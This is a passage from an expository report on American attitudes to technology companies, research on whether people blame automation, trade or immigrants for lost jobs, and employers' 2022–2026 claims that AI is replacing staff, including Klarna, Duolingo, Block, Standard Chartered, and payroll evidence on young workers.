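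The rest of the gap in 2025 probably comes from the different answer choices in the two questions. Of the 46% who viewed the companies positively in 2019, about two-thirds chose "somewhat positive". Gallup's confidence question has no such answer. A person with mildly good feelings about Google might well choose "some" confidence, which Gallup leaves out of its total. The same opinion therefore raises the industry's positive rating in August but not the companies' confidence rating in June.

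The two industries' ratings have also diverged since the techlash. The computer industry's rating fell to 50% in 2022 but had nearly returned to its 2019 level by 2025. The internet industry's rating stayed at 36% from 2022 to 2024. Gallup reports that its 19 middling sectors, which include the internet industry, scored between 29% and 43% in 2025, so it can have regained at most a few points of what it lost after 2015.

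### Did people mean it?

Some writers thought that the techlash was mostly a quarrel between the companies and politicians or journalists. *Amidst "Techlash," Many Americans Still View Technology Industry in a Positive Light*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, cites a 2017 Pew poll that asked what had most improved American life in the past 50 years. Technology came first with 42%, three times the share for medicine and health. But people can be grateful for computers and still distrust Facebook, as Gallup's two industry ratings show.

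Polls about single companies are stronger evidence for this view. In the SurveyMonkey poll, 85% had a favourable opinion of Amazon, 76% of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and 49% of Facebook. Gallup's figure of 46% for the three companies together is much lower than those for Amazon and Alphabet, partly because Gallup offered a neutral answer, which 22% chose. Naming Facebook in the same question may also have made people who like Amazon or Google less likely to answer favourably.

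People also kept using the products. The Knight survey's report cites estimates that time spent on social media rose from 109 minutes a day in 2015 to 153 minutes. People could distrust the companies and still use their products, because leaving Facebook meant losing touch with friends who remained there. Gallup and the Knight Foundation suggest that people stayed partly because the big companies' dominance left them few other options.

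Use and trust did go together to some extent. In the American Institutional Confidence Poll, occasional and heavy users of social media were more likely than others to have gained confidence in the companies. In the Knight survey, 52% of people who never got local news from Facebook had no trust at all in social media companies' decisions about content, compared with 34% of those who got local news there every day.

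People's views on what should be done about technology companies make a stronger case that their distrust was shallow. In 2019 Gallup found that 48% wanted more regulation of these companies and 50% wanted the same amount or less. EPIC's *Gallup Poll* (2019), a summary by a privacy group, puts support for more regulation at roughly 60% among Democrats and union members. The Hill's *Poll* reports that, in a survey during Trump's first term, 53% of registered voters preferred to let big technology firms operate freely when the only alternative was regulation. The Knight survey found Americans split almost evenly on breaking the companies up. Although 84% had little or no trust in social media companies to make the right decisions about content, 55% preferred to leave those decisions to the companies rather than the government.

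People distrusted technology companies but did not agree on a remedy, and many trusted the government no more. Between August 2019 and early 2021, the share of Americans with a *very* negative view of the companies rose from 10% to 22%, and support for more regulation reached 57%. Distrust persisted, and in June 2026, more than eight years after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, Gallup found confidence in large technology companies at 20%.

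## Whom people blame for lost jobs: the research of 2016–2026

Polls during the techlash seldom asked whom people blamed for lost jobs. Political scientists took up the question after 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and Donald Trump won the American presidency. Resentment of globalisation had helped both campaigns, and Trump promised to bring back factory jobs by taxing imports. But between 1987 and 2018 American manufacturing output almost doubled while employment in the sector fell by 30%, which suggests that machines and better methods had replaced more workers than foreign competition had.

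Politicians and voters rarely mentioned automation. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, report that by April 2020 Trump had used the words "trade" or "tariff" in at least 528 tweets and "automation", "robot" or "technology" in only 29. In 2016 the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asked people to name the most important problem facing the country, and three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

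Many researchers explain this as misattributed blame, in which people blame one cause, such as immigration, for losses caused by another, such as automation. This explanation works only if technology caused most of the losses. Most economists think it did, but trade caused some too. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit 2022) cites work by David Autor and colleagues, who found that Chinese competition raised unemployment and lowered wages in the United States. A worker who blames trade because Chinese imports closed her factory is right.

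### Robots and radical-right votes

Some researchers looked for the effect in election results. Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job* describes work by Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig. They estimated that exposure to automation made people 2.8 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party, according to The World's *The Italian job* (2022). That is an increase of more than half, since only 4.8% would otherwise have done so, but more than nine in ten exposed workers still did not vote for such a party. Ladreit adds that the three also found a much smaller rise in votes for the radical left.

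Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that places with more robots swung towards Trump in 2016. According to Chaudoin and Mangini, the three researchers thought the affected workers had probably not recognised the true cause of their troubles.

Some workers benefit from automation, and this affects how they vote too. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of British workers between 1997 and 2017. Those with middling or high levels of education benefited from new technology and became more likely to vote and to support the party in government. In Germany, regions that invested heavily in robots lost factory jobs but gained service jobs, and the people in those new jobs tended to support mainstream parties. Automation can therefore change how the workers it harms vote without deciding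 an election.

None of this shows whom the voters blamed. A man who turns to the radical right after his factory installs robots may think immigrants took his job, be angry with the government, or miss the standing the job gave him.

### Workers at risk in the 2016 election survey

*Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu, 2023) studies blame through people's opinions instead of their votes. Wu, a political scientist, starts from the observation that Americans like technology even though they worry that it takes jobs. In an earlier study, she used the 2016 American National Election Studies, which had asked people to describe their work in their own words. She matched 2,652 workers to detailed occupations and gave each occupation a score from 0 to 1 for how likely computers were to take it over. The scores came from Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne, who had judged 70 occupations by hand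 with the help of machine-learning researchers and estimated the rest with a statistical model.

Workers at higher risk wanted tighter limits on immigration and more strongly opposed free trade agreements. The link held after controlling for education, income, party, nationalism, attitudes to other ethnic groups, the number of immigrants living nearby and import competition in each worker's industry. There was no clear link between risk and views on offshoring, perhaps because 70% of all respondents already wanted the government to discourage companies from hiring abroad.

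Automation and trade often hit the same workers, so a machinist who opposes imports may be protecting his own job from them. To test this, she repeated the analysis for people whose jobs hardly compete with imports, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers. The link between automation risk and opposition to imports was about as strong or stronger. That is decent evidence that at-risk workers were not just defending themselves against trade. It is weaker evidence about immigration, because immigrants can compete for some jobs that imports can't replace, such as serving in a restaurant.

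Workers who still had jobs in heavily automated occupations were no more hostile to immigration than others, and they were friendlier to trade, perhaps because the machines had made their employers more competitive. Among people who were unemployed or had stopped looking for work, those from heavily automated occupations were more opposed to trade and immigration. This is what one would expect if displaced workers blamed foreigners, but the survey did not record why people had left their jobs.

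The study rests on a single survey, so it cannot show that the risk of automation changed anyone's mind. The blame is also inferred, because nobody asked these workers what or whom they held responsible.

Foreigners might attract more blame than machines for several reasons. People like technology. In 2011 only 6.9% of Americans thought that more emphasis on developing it would be a bad thing. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues found in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* that most Spanish workers also thought well of new workplace technology. A plant that closes and reopens abroad makes the news, while a machine usually replaces people out of public view. Politicians can also easily campaign against foreigners as an outgroup and propose a wall or a tariff that sounds like a remedy, but it is much harder to persuade voters that their own country's factories should be less efficient.

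### Telling people about automation

The political scientist Baobao Zhang, then at MIT, tested whether people blame immigrants only because they overlook automation. She ran three survey experiments, polls in which randomly chosen groups get different information or questions. People who saw evidence that automation was by far the greater threat to jobs still opposed immigration and trade, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). Nor did they become keener on policies to prepare workers for new technology, according to a summary by Zhang quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). Ladreit reports that the information did correct their beliefs about the threat to American jobs.

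In a 2023 article that also describes an experiment, Wu argues that people who hear about technology taking jobs try to protect American workers with policies against outgroups. According to Ladreit's summary of the results, however, news of automation did not on average change support for limits on trade or immigration, although Democrats and Republicans reacted differently. It did make people more willing to restrict companies' use of new technology.

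Ladreit ran a larger test in August and September 2022. A representative sample of 2,977 Americans read a short news-style article about a food manufacturer that was laying off 20% of its staff. One group's article gave no reason. A second group's article said machines would replace the workers. A third group read the second version after learning that the World Bank ranked the American government among the most effective in the world. Because everyone read about layoffs, any difference between the first two groups must come from the cause of the layoffs and not from the shock of the news.

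Ladreit asked about retraining, financial help, taxes on firms, regulation, tariffs and immigration limits, and learning that machines were responsible hardly changed support for any of them. Support for the two nationalist policies, tariffs and immigration limits, fell by 0.03 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Ladreit had chosen a sample large enough to detect a change of 0.13, so the study could have missed only a smaller shift.

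Ladreit nevertheless found signs of misplaced blame among people who said a robot had once displaced them. When the article gave no cause, their support for immigration limits was 0.42 standard deviations higher than other people's. When the article named machines as the cause, the gap shrank to 0.16 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ladreit concludes that mistaken beliefs about the cause explain part of the hostility to immigrants.

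This evidence is weaker than it looks. The two gaps differ by 0.26, and Ladreit's figures imply a standard error of about 0.18 for that difference, so chance could easily have produced it. The logic is also flawed, because these people had told Ladreit that a robot took their job, so their hostility to immigration did not come from ignorance of what had happened to them.

The weakness of a short article against views people have held for years is at most part of the explanation, because the economists Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik found that similar stories about jobs lost to trade strongly increased demand for protection, while stories about automation did little. People may also have moved in opposite directions, leaving an average change close to zero. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that scientific information about automation reduced Americans' and Germans' worries, but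 its effect on the policies they wanted depended on their earlier beliefs, and some of the effects ran in opposite directions. Many people may also oppose immigration for reasons that have little to do with jobs, in which case no fact about robots would change their minds.

### Why voters may leave American machines alone

Chaudoin and Mangini offer an explanation in which voters need not be mistaken. In their model, an economic shock makes one group richer and another poorer, and a voter chooses a mix of two remedies. The government can restrict the cause, with a tariff on imports or a limit on automation, and it can compensate the losers, for instance through unemployment benefits.

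Both remedies reduce total income. In the paper's numerical illustration, the winners start with an income of 22.5 and the losers with 7.5. A restriction of size *p* cuts the gain from the shock from 10 to 10 − *p*², and the winners lose five units of income for every unit the losers gain. If the winners instead transfer *t*, the losers receive ln(*t* + 1). The first small transfer therefore costs the winners little more than the losers receive, and the cost of each additional unit the losers receive rises to five only when *t* reaches 4. A voter who cares only about incomes would use transfers alone up to that point, and add restrictions only to redistribute more.

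A nationalist voter also wants her country to export more and import less. She likes a tariff for its own sake, and since it already protects some jobs, she sees less need for benefits. But in a country like the United States, which exports automation technology, limiting automation would hurt American firms. She therefore wants fewer limits and more benefits when American-made machines have taken the jobs.

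Chaudoin and Mangini wrote a news article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan and showed it to 3,154 Americans in September and October 2020. The article had four versions, in which the company replaced workers with American technology, replaced them with technology from Europe and Asia, moved their jobs abroad, or moved their jobs to another state. People then rated three remedies from 0 to 100: higher unemployment benefits, higher tariffs on cars, and rules limiting automation.

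When the jobs moved abroad, people wanted more government action of every kind, by about 10 points on a combined scale of 300, than when the jobs moved to another state. Neither version about automation had this effect. The study's main interest was how people divided their support between the remedies. When American technology had replaced the workers, benefits received about 39% of the total, tariffs 32% and limits on automation 28%. The share for benefits was about two points lower when the technology was foreign and three points lower when the jobs went abroad. Foreign technology also raised the share for limits on automation by a little over two points.

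These shifts are in the direction the model predicts, but they are small, and benefits took the largest share in all four versions. Contrary to one prediction, people who read that the jobs had gone abroad did not give tariffs a significantly larger share than people who read that the jobs had gone to another state. Only 63% of respondents could correctly name the cause of the layoffs at the end of the survey, which probably made the differences look smaller than they were.

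The experiment still weakens the argument that people blame the wrong cause for lost jobs. Every participant read what had caused the layoffs, and those who read about American machines still preferred paying benefits to limiting the machines. Voters may know that machines replaced workers but not want the government to limit the machines. By Chaudoin and Mangini's reasoning, they would object more to machines from China.

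### The country's jobs and one's own

Like Gallup's polls, the academic surveys found that people feared more for the country's jobs than for their own. Arntz and colleagues found that a majority in the United States and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment overall, while only a quarter worried about their own prospects. In Ladreit's study, people who read that machines had caused the layoffs were more pessimistic about technology's effect on American jobs, but not about its effect on their own.

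This may be why the articles did not change anyone's politics. Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, gave people information about their own occupations instead. They first asked 4,284 American workers and jobseekers how likely they were, within ten years, to lose their job or fail to find one because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was 35%, and almost 40% of people put the risk above half. The average was under a quarter in teaching, social work and protective services, and nearly half in transport and food preparation. Among the top tenth of earners, people under 40 put their risk at nearly 50%, and older people at less than 30%.

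People who feared for their jobs wanted more redistribution. Those certain of losing their job favoured an average income tax rate of about a third, compared with below 15% among those who saw no risk. Because anxious people may differ from others in many ways, Golin and Rauh also ran an experiment in which they told a randomly chosen half of the sample the average risk that workers in the same occupation had estimated in a 2020 survey. They told some of these people that the figure came from expert economists at Oxford and others that it came from people in jobs like theirs, but this made little difference.

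People who learned that the risk was higher than they had thought wanted higher taxes and a larger basic income, and said they were more likely to join a union. They did not become more likely to retrain or change occupation. When the risk figure they were given was at least 50 points above their own guess, their preferred tax rate rose by four points and their preferred basic income more than doubled. Gaps that large were probably rare, since the figures were averages for whole occupations. People who learned that the risk was lower than they had thought hardly changed their views on tax, but they trusted politicians more.

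So information about automation can change what people want from the government if it concerns their own job. Here, it moved them towards the state and the unions. The figures they saw are a poor guide to the actual danger, however, because they were other workers' guesses. Several surveys have found little or no relation between the risk people perceive and the risk experts assign to their occupation.

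### Was the employer wrong to automate?

An engineer can be complicit in layoffs only if the layoffs were wrong, and Ladreit asked people how fair they were. People who had read that machines caused the layoffs did not find them any more unfair than people who had read no cause. Ladreit also made everyone choose between two statements: that firms are justified in replacing people with robots if they get better work at lower cost, or that there should be limits. Among people who had read no cause, 35.7% chose the first statement. Reading that machines caused the layoffs raised that share by 4.2 points.

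Respondents still expected the employer to help. Among those who were not told why the workers had lost their jobs, 84% said that firms should probably or definitely be responsible for helping them. More than 70% said the same about the government, 64% about the workers themselves, and 56% about charities and other civil society groups. Learning that the cause was automation did not change the figure for firms. Expecting firms to help after any layoff is different from blaming them for automating. Pollsters asked again in 2026 who should pay for lost jobs.

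Magistro and colleagues examined what makes automation seem fair. They told about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States about a firm introducing new labour-saving technology. One group read a news article about the jobs and wages that workers would lose. Another read in general terms that the technology would eliminate some jobs, create others and possibly lower prices. A third saw several tables with specific changes in prices, jobs and wages, which the researchers varied at random.

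People who read only about the losses thought the decision least fair. Those who read the vague account of costs and benefits thought it fairest, perhaps because they imagined larger gains than the tables showed. Among the factors in the tables, price mattered most by far. People were much more likely to call the decision fair when the product became 20% or 50% cheaper. They also cared about how many jobs disappeared and about wage cuts, but not about wage rises. It made no difference whether the firm produced cars, planes, smartphones or vaccines.

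This is awkward for an employer that keeps the savings. The call centre in the earlier example is not much better off, because passing on everything it saved would give each customer only $2 a year. Few firms could match the price cuts in the experiment.

Opinions about policy did not change with opinions about fairness. All three groups preferred retraining to any other response and ranked limits on trade and skilled immigration lowest. Magistro and colleagues think politicians could still change this by how they talk about automation. They cite an experiment by Karen Jeffrey in which political rhetoric about an automation shock made people more likely to think the resulting inequality unfair, which in turn raised support for redistribution.

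These questions do not mention engineers. Ladreit's list of who should help had four entries, and the makers of the machines were not among them. Chaudoin and Mangini told some people where the technology came from and showed them a picture of the headquarters of Cisco or Alibaba, but asked them about remedies, not responsibility. Magistro and colleagues asked about the firm that used the technology. These experiments can show that many people excuse an employer for automating, but not what those people think of the company that sold the machine or the engineer who designed it.

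### Losing a job to a robot

A dismissed worker can resent the colleague who competed for her job or the employer who chose him over her. Common sense, more than experimental evidence, suggests that a robot is a poor target for resentment because it has no motives. The worker can still blame whoever decided to buy it.

In experiments reported in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) found that people would rather see other workers replaced by humans than by robots, but would rather lose their own job to a robot. The researchers attribute this to pride, since people compare themselves unfavorably with a human replacement and feel less humiliated by a machine. Losing a job to a robot, however, made people more worried about their economic future, presumably because a robot threatens the next job as well.

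According to Big Think, a third of the 296 manufacturing workers in one survey expected technology to replace them soon, and those workers would still rather lose their job to a robot than to a person.

Automation may provoke less anger and more fear than other causes of job loss. Christoph Fuchs suggested to the Technical University of Munich (2019) that workers' representatives might react less strongly to automation than to outsourcing. Walter Reuther's refusal to back the Ford workers who struck against automation in 1954 fits this suggestion, but the strike itself does not. Fuchs also thought that people who lose their job to a robot need new skills more than restored self-esteem, which matches the popularity of retraining in the later surveys.

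### Since ChatGPT

Nearly all of these experiments were about factories and robots, and Golin, Rauh and Ladreit finished their surveys before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI could plausibly change the results because it threatens office workers who once felt safe, and because it comes from a handful of famous companies with famous bosses whom people can blame.

Using generative AI does not by itself seem to frighten people. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, ran an online experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Those who used generative AI did not think their own jobs were at greater risk, and they came to have a better opinion of it and to be more supportive of progressive social policy. This result does not fit researchers' usual assumption that people want a stronger welfare state because they are afraid for themselves.

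Zhang and Anil Menon showed people forecasts for the arrival of "transformative AI" that ranged from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses to come or their support for government responses such as retraining. This result may already be out of date, since Gallup recorded a rise in American workers' fear for their own jobs in 2026.

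The most recent and largest study, Jacobs's *What is Work For?* (2026), surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and grouped workers by what they valued most in their job: pay, purpose, company or status. In all four groups, workers who thought AI likely to replace them did not differ significantly from others in their support for right-wing or populist parties. This seems to conflict with the studies of robots and radical-right votes, which may be because those studies mostly measured how far machines had spread in people's regions or occupations. Jacobs measured what people expected to happen to them, which may be a poor guide to their exposure.

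Workers who expected AI to replace them even viewed its effect on politics more favourably than others did. One reason is that many of them were optimistic about other workers' prospects. Among them, about half of those who worked mainly for purpose, company or status thought AI would be good for the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for pay. Workers who expected AI to damage jobs across their industry were much more hostile to it. In Britain, they were also more likely to agree that the political and economic system is rigged to serve the rich and powerful.

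That last answer comes closest in this research to blaming the people who own the technology, though the statement mentions neither AI nor its makers. Jacobs stresses that the survey shows only correlations, and that gloomy or alienated people may be quicker to see a threat. The Indian sample was online only. Google DeepMind, which builds AI systems, supported the survey and employs its author.

Jacobs also warns governments that benefits may not end resentment over lost jobs. About three-quarters of workers said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would not leave even for 120% of it. That share was similar among rich and poor workers. The offer was hypothetical, so people may have overstated their attachment to work. Still, workers who value a job for more than its pay would lose something that benefits can't replace, and they may keep looking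 for someone to blame after the money arrives.

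## Employers say AI is replacing staff, 2022–2026

Researchers who studied blame for lost jobs had to write their own news stories about companies replacing workers with machines, because employers seldom admitted to doing so. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, chief executives began to say it openly. Companies selling AI made some of the boldest claims, but by late 2026 employment data did not yet support those claims.

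### Amodei's forecast

The best-known forecast came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise American unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In a labour force of about 170 million, those rates would mean 17 to 34 million unemployed people, compared with about 7 million at the time.

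Amodei said AI producers had a duty to be honest about what was coming. He suggested governments could take perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model and redistribute it. He had spent that day on stage promoting Claude's ability to write code, and he acknowledged the contradiction. He also knew critics thought he was exaggerating to advertise his product.

Amodei's forecast changed several times over the following year, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he was more hopeful, saying that if software did 90% of a job, people would do the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive. This argument relies on the Jevons paradox, the observation that making something cheaper to use can increase total use of it. Ten times the productivity keeps everyone employed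 only if customers want ten times as much work. In June he warned again of lasting job losses and called for a universal basic income and for wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who have to take worse jobs.

A month later Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within another year. The rate was 4.2% in June 2026, about where it had been when Amodei spoke to Axios. Amodei's five years run until 2030, so he may still be right, but the early end of his range has passed without the rise he predicted.

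Others in the industry wanted such forecasts to stop. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, blamed "executives with a God complex" for the public's growing hostility, according to The National (2026).

### "Stop Hiring Humans"

In late 2024 Artisan, a San Francisco start-up, put up billboards that read "Stop Hiring Humans". Its software found potential customers and wrote sales emails to them, which is only part of a salesperson's job. Artisan was still hiring people, and its chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, conceded that the advertisements were somewhat dystopian and said he had wanted to attract attention.

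Most software companies say their products help staff, even when buyers use them to cut jobs. Artisan told passers-by that its product was meant to replace them, so its slogan was convenient to quote for anyone who believed the whole industry had the same aim.

### Klarna's chatbot

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched a customer service chatbot built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. That year it said the chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, and it had stopped hiring, according to Fortune (2024). Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said AI could do every job, including his own.

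In May 2025 Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that customers should always be able to reach a human, and PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the company was testing an "Uber-type" arrangement in which agents log in from home. Many newspapers concluded that the chatbot had failed. Siemiatkowski replied that Klarna was giving it more work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. By February 2026 the company said the chatbot was doing the work of 800 agents.

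The figure of 700 agents is an estimate of the work the chatbot did, and Klarna did not dismiss 700 people. Klarna also had a few thousand agents employed by outside contractors, whom it hoped the new arrangement would eventually replace. Its headcount excludes contractors' staff, so the chatbot may explain little of the fall in its own workforce.

*Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) puts Klarna's workforce at more than 7,000 in 2022 and fewer than 3,000 in early 2026. Klarna reports a 49% drop since the end of 2022, a period in which its revenue doubled. The different starting dates probably explain much of the gap between these figures, because Klarna laid off about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released.

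Since then Klarna has relied mostly on not replacing the roughly 20% of staff who leave each year. At that rate a company of 3,000 that hired nobody would shrink to 1,920 in two years, so Klarna could reach Siemiatkowski's forecast of fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030 without layoffs. As in the call-centre example, would-be applicants lose out.

### Duolingo's memo

Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, cut 10% of its contractors in January 2024. In April 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, published a memo declaring the company "AI-first". According to HR Grapevine (2025), Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do, and a team could hire only if it could not automate more of its work. Managers would also consider employees' use of AI in performance reviews.

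The memo drew weeks of criticism, especially on TikTok, and in May von Ahn published another. He wrote, "I do not see AI as replacing what our employees do" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and added that Duolingo was hiring as fast as before. In August he said that the company had never laid off full-time staff and that the number of contractors would vary with its needs (Fortune, 2025).

Von Ahn's statements are compatible, because the memo threatened contractors and the reassurance covered employees. Many readers probably missed the distinction, but it meant that contractors could lose work without Duolingo announcing a layoff.

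The backlash does not seem to have hurt Duolingo much at first. The company was worth $16.8 billion in August 2025, three months after the worst of the criticism. Its value had fallen to $5.7 billion by July 2026, according to *Duolingo CEO Luis von Ahn on AI* (Javed, 2026), but the memo is unlikely to have caused a drop that came so much later.

### Block cuts 4,000 jobs

On 26 February 2026 Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, announced that it would lay off about 4,000 of its more than 10,000 employees. He said the business was strong. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," he told shareholders, according to Kurtenbach (2026). He predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year. *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Block's shares were up nearly 18% the next day.

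Block's rapid hiring during the pandemic suggests another explanation for the cut. According to The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI*, the company grew from 3,900 employees at the end of 2019 to 12,500 three years later. In November 2023 it capped its workforce at 12,000. Dorsey admitted that he had hired too many people during the pandemic and had been wrong to build separate organisations for Block's two main products, Square and Cash App. Even after the cut, Block had about 50% more employees than in 2019.

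Dorsey also set a target of more than $2 million in gross profit per employee. Block's gross profit was $2.87 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or about $11.5 billion a year. That is $1.9 million for each of the 6,000 employees left after the layoffs. If gross profit held steady, Block could almost reach the target through the layoffs alone, even without gains from AI tools.

Former employees disagreed about the cause. Aaron Zamost, once Square's head of communications, wrote that "not even Block itself" knew whether AI was replacing the work, according to Tangermann's *A Machine Learning Engineer Thought He Was Safe From AI Layoffs*. The engineer in the headline said the tools had already taken over much of his work. Both may be right, since a company can have too many staff and also have useful software. AI's share of the layoffs can't be measured without knowing how many people Dorsey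 would have dismissed anyway, and Block did not publish an estimate.

### "Lower-value human capital"

Standard Chartered, a London-based bank that does most of its business in Asia, said in May 2026 that it would cut up to 8,000 jobs within four years. Its chief executive, Bill Winters, said at an investor event in Hong Kong on 19 May that the bank was in some cases replacing "lower-value human capital" with the money it was investing, according to Mothership's *StanChart CEO says sorry for ‘lower-value human capital’ phrase* (2026).

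The bank said the next day that people had taken the remark out of context. Winters then wrote that he had meant lower-value *roles* were more vulnerable, and that the bank had a responsibility to help staff move into better ones. On 22 May he apologised for his choice of words. A global union federation was not satisfied and said he should remember that "we are talking about thousands of people and families", according to Bloomberg's *Bill Winters ‘Lower-Value Human’ Apology Not Enough for Unions* (2026).

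Winters apologised for the phrase but kept the plan. The correction mattered because, although it is ordinary business language to say that a task is worth little to a bank, he had seemed to say it of the people doing the task. Few other executives had explained the reasoning behind automation so bluntly to investors, who want to hear about savings, when staff could also hear.

### AI washing

AI washing means presenting layoffs made for other reasons as the result of AI. Crediting AI lets an executive seem ahead of competitors instead of admitting to having hired too many people. Investors may reward that explanation, as Block's share price suggests, although they may simply have liked the lower wage bill. A January 2026 Oxford Economics report, which Angelo cites, found that many layoffs that chief executives attributed to AI came from past overhiring.

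Outsiders find it hard to tell whether AI really replaced staff, as the call-centre example shows. Suppose the owner dismisses 40 of its 100 agents and says that AI replaced them. If the claim is true, the software was already handling 2,000 of the 5,000 daily calls, or started to do so soon afterwards, and callers still got their problems solved. But if the company had lost 40% of its customers to a rival, it would also need 40 fewer agents and could issue the same press release.

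A company's claim that AI replaced staff is more credible if the software was in daily use before the layoffs or very soon after, the cuts fell mainly on people whose tasks it can do, and output held steady with fewer staff. If the company soon hires people for the same work, perhaps through a contractor or in a cheaper country, then the software did not replace them. If it doubled or tripled its staff during the pandemic, overhiring is an obvious alternative explanation. Klarna passes some of these tests because its revenue doubled while its staff halved, though it did return to hiring customer service agents. Block's announcement included much less evidence that tools were doing the dismissed employees' work.

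AI can cause layoffs even when no software is doing the dismissed workers' jobs on the day they leave. A company may cut staff to pay for data centres, or because it expects AI to do their work later. Dorsey's wish to act before he was forced to suggests that this expectation was part of his thinking.

Companies can also play down AI's role in job cuts. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned employees in June 2025 that AI would reduce the number of jobs. The company cut 14,000 positions in October and 16,000 more in January, then said AI was not the reason, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Some of the most coveted jobs in America aren’t safe anymore*. The reaction to Duolingo's memo gives companies good reason to prefer explanations such as "reducing bureaucracy".

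These incentives make counts of AI layoffs unreliable. American employers cited AI for 121,401 announced job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that this was about 20% of all announced cuts, making AI the second most common reason after economic conditions. In October, employers cited AI for only 1,265 cuts. American employers typically lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people a month, so even if every AI claim were true, the ten-month total would be less than 1% of all dismissals. But Challenger's count leaves out jobs that employers never advertised.

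### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed evidence on those missing jobs comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with or do, and compared employment in November 2022 and June 2026.

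The study found no widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the group most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment from 2022 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among older workers.

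The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Those already in these jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, and held up where people mostly use it to help with their own work. A policy brief from another Stanford institute, SIEPR, shows the same split by age among customer service representatives, the occupation in the call-centre example.

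Critics disputed the first version of the study as soon as it appeared in August 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Economists at Google suggested that rising interest rates explained the gap, since the Federal Reserve began raising them eight months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the result barely changed when they accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. It also barely changed when they excluded technology firms or computing jobs, so a slump in the tech industry alone cannot explain it.

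Education is a more serious problem for the estimate. Young workers' employment growth differed by 18 percentage points between the groups most and least exposed to AI. When the researchers also accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference fell to 9 points. In another version of the sample, it fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. The larger figure is better if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach, and the smaller one is better if something else hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

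Young workers' employment in AI-exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed jobs. It was already falling back before ChatGPT appeared, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) notes. But by November 2022 it had returned to its earlier level relative to the least exposed jobs, and it then dropped about 17 points below that level, so the end of the boom cannot explain the whole decline.

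ADP's clients may not represent the country either, since they tend to be large and manufacturers are overrepresented. Between 2022 and 2024, the employment gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to rule out zero. In a summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers say the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. They describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

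McCrory's finding that unemployment had not risen in exposed occupations can be consistent with this, because the two measures cover different people. American statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has applied for accounting jobs for a year and never held one doesn't count as an unemployed accountant, so a fall in hiring can leave an occupation's unemployment rate unchanged. McCrory also noted that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had weakened.

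### Evidence from other countries and other data

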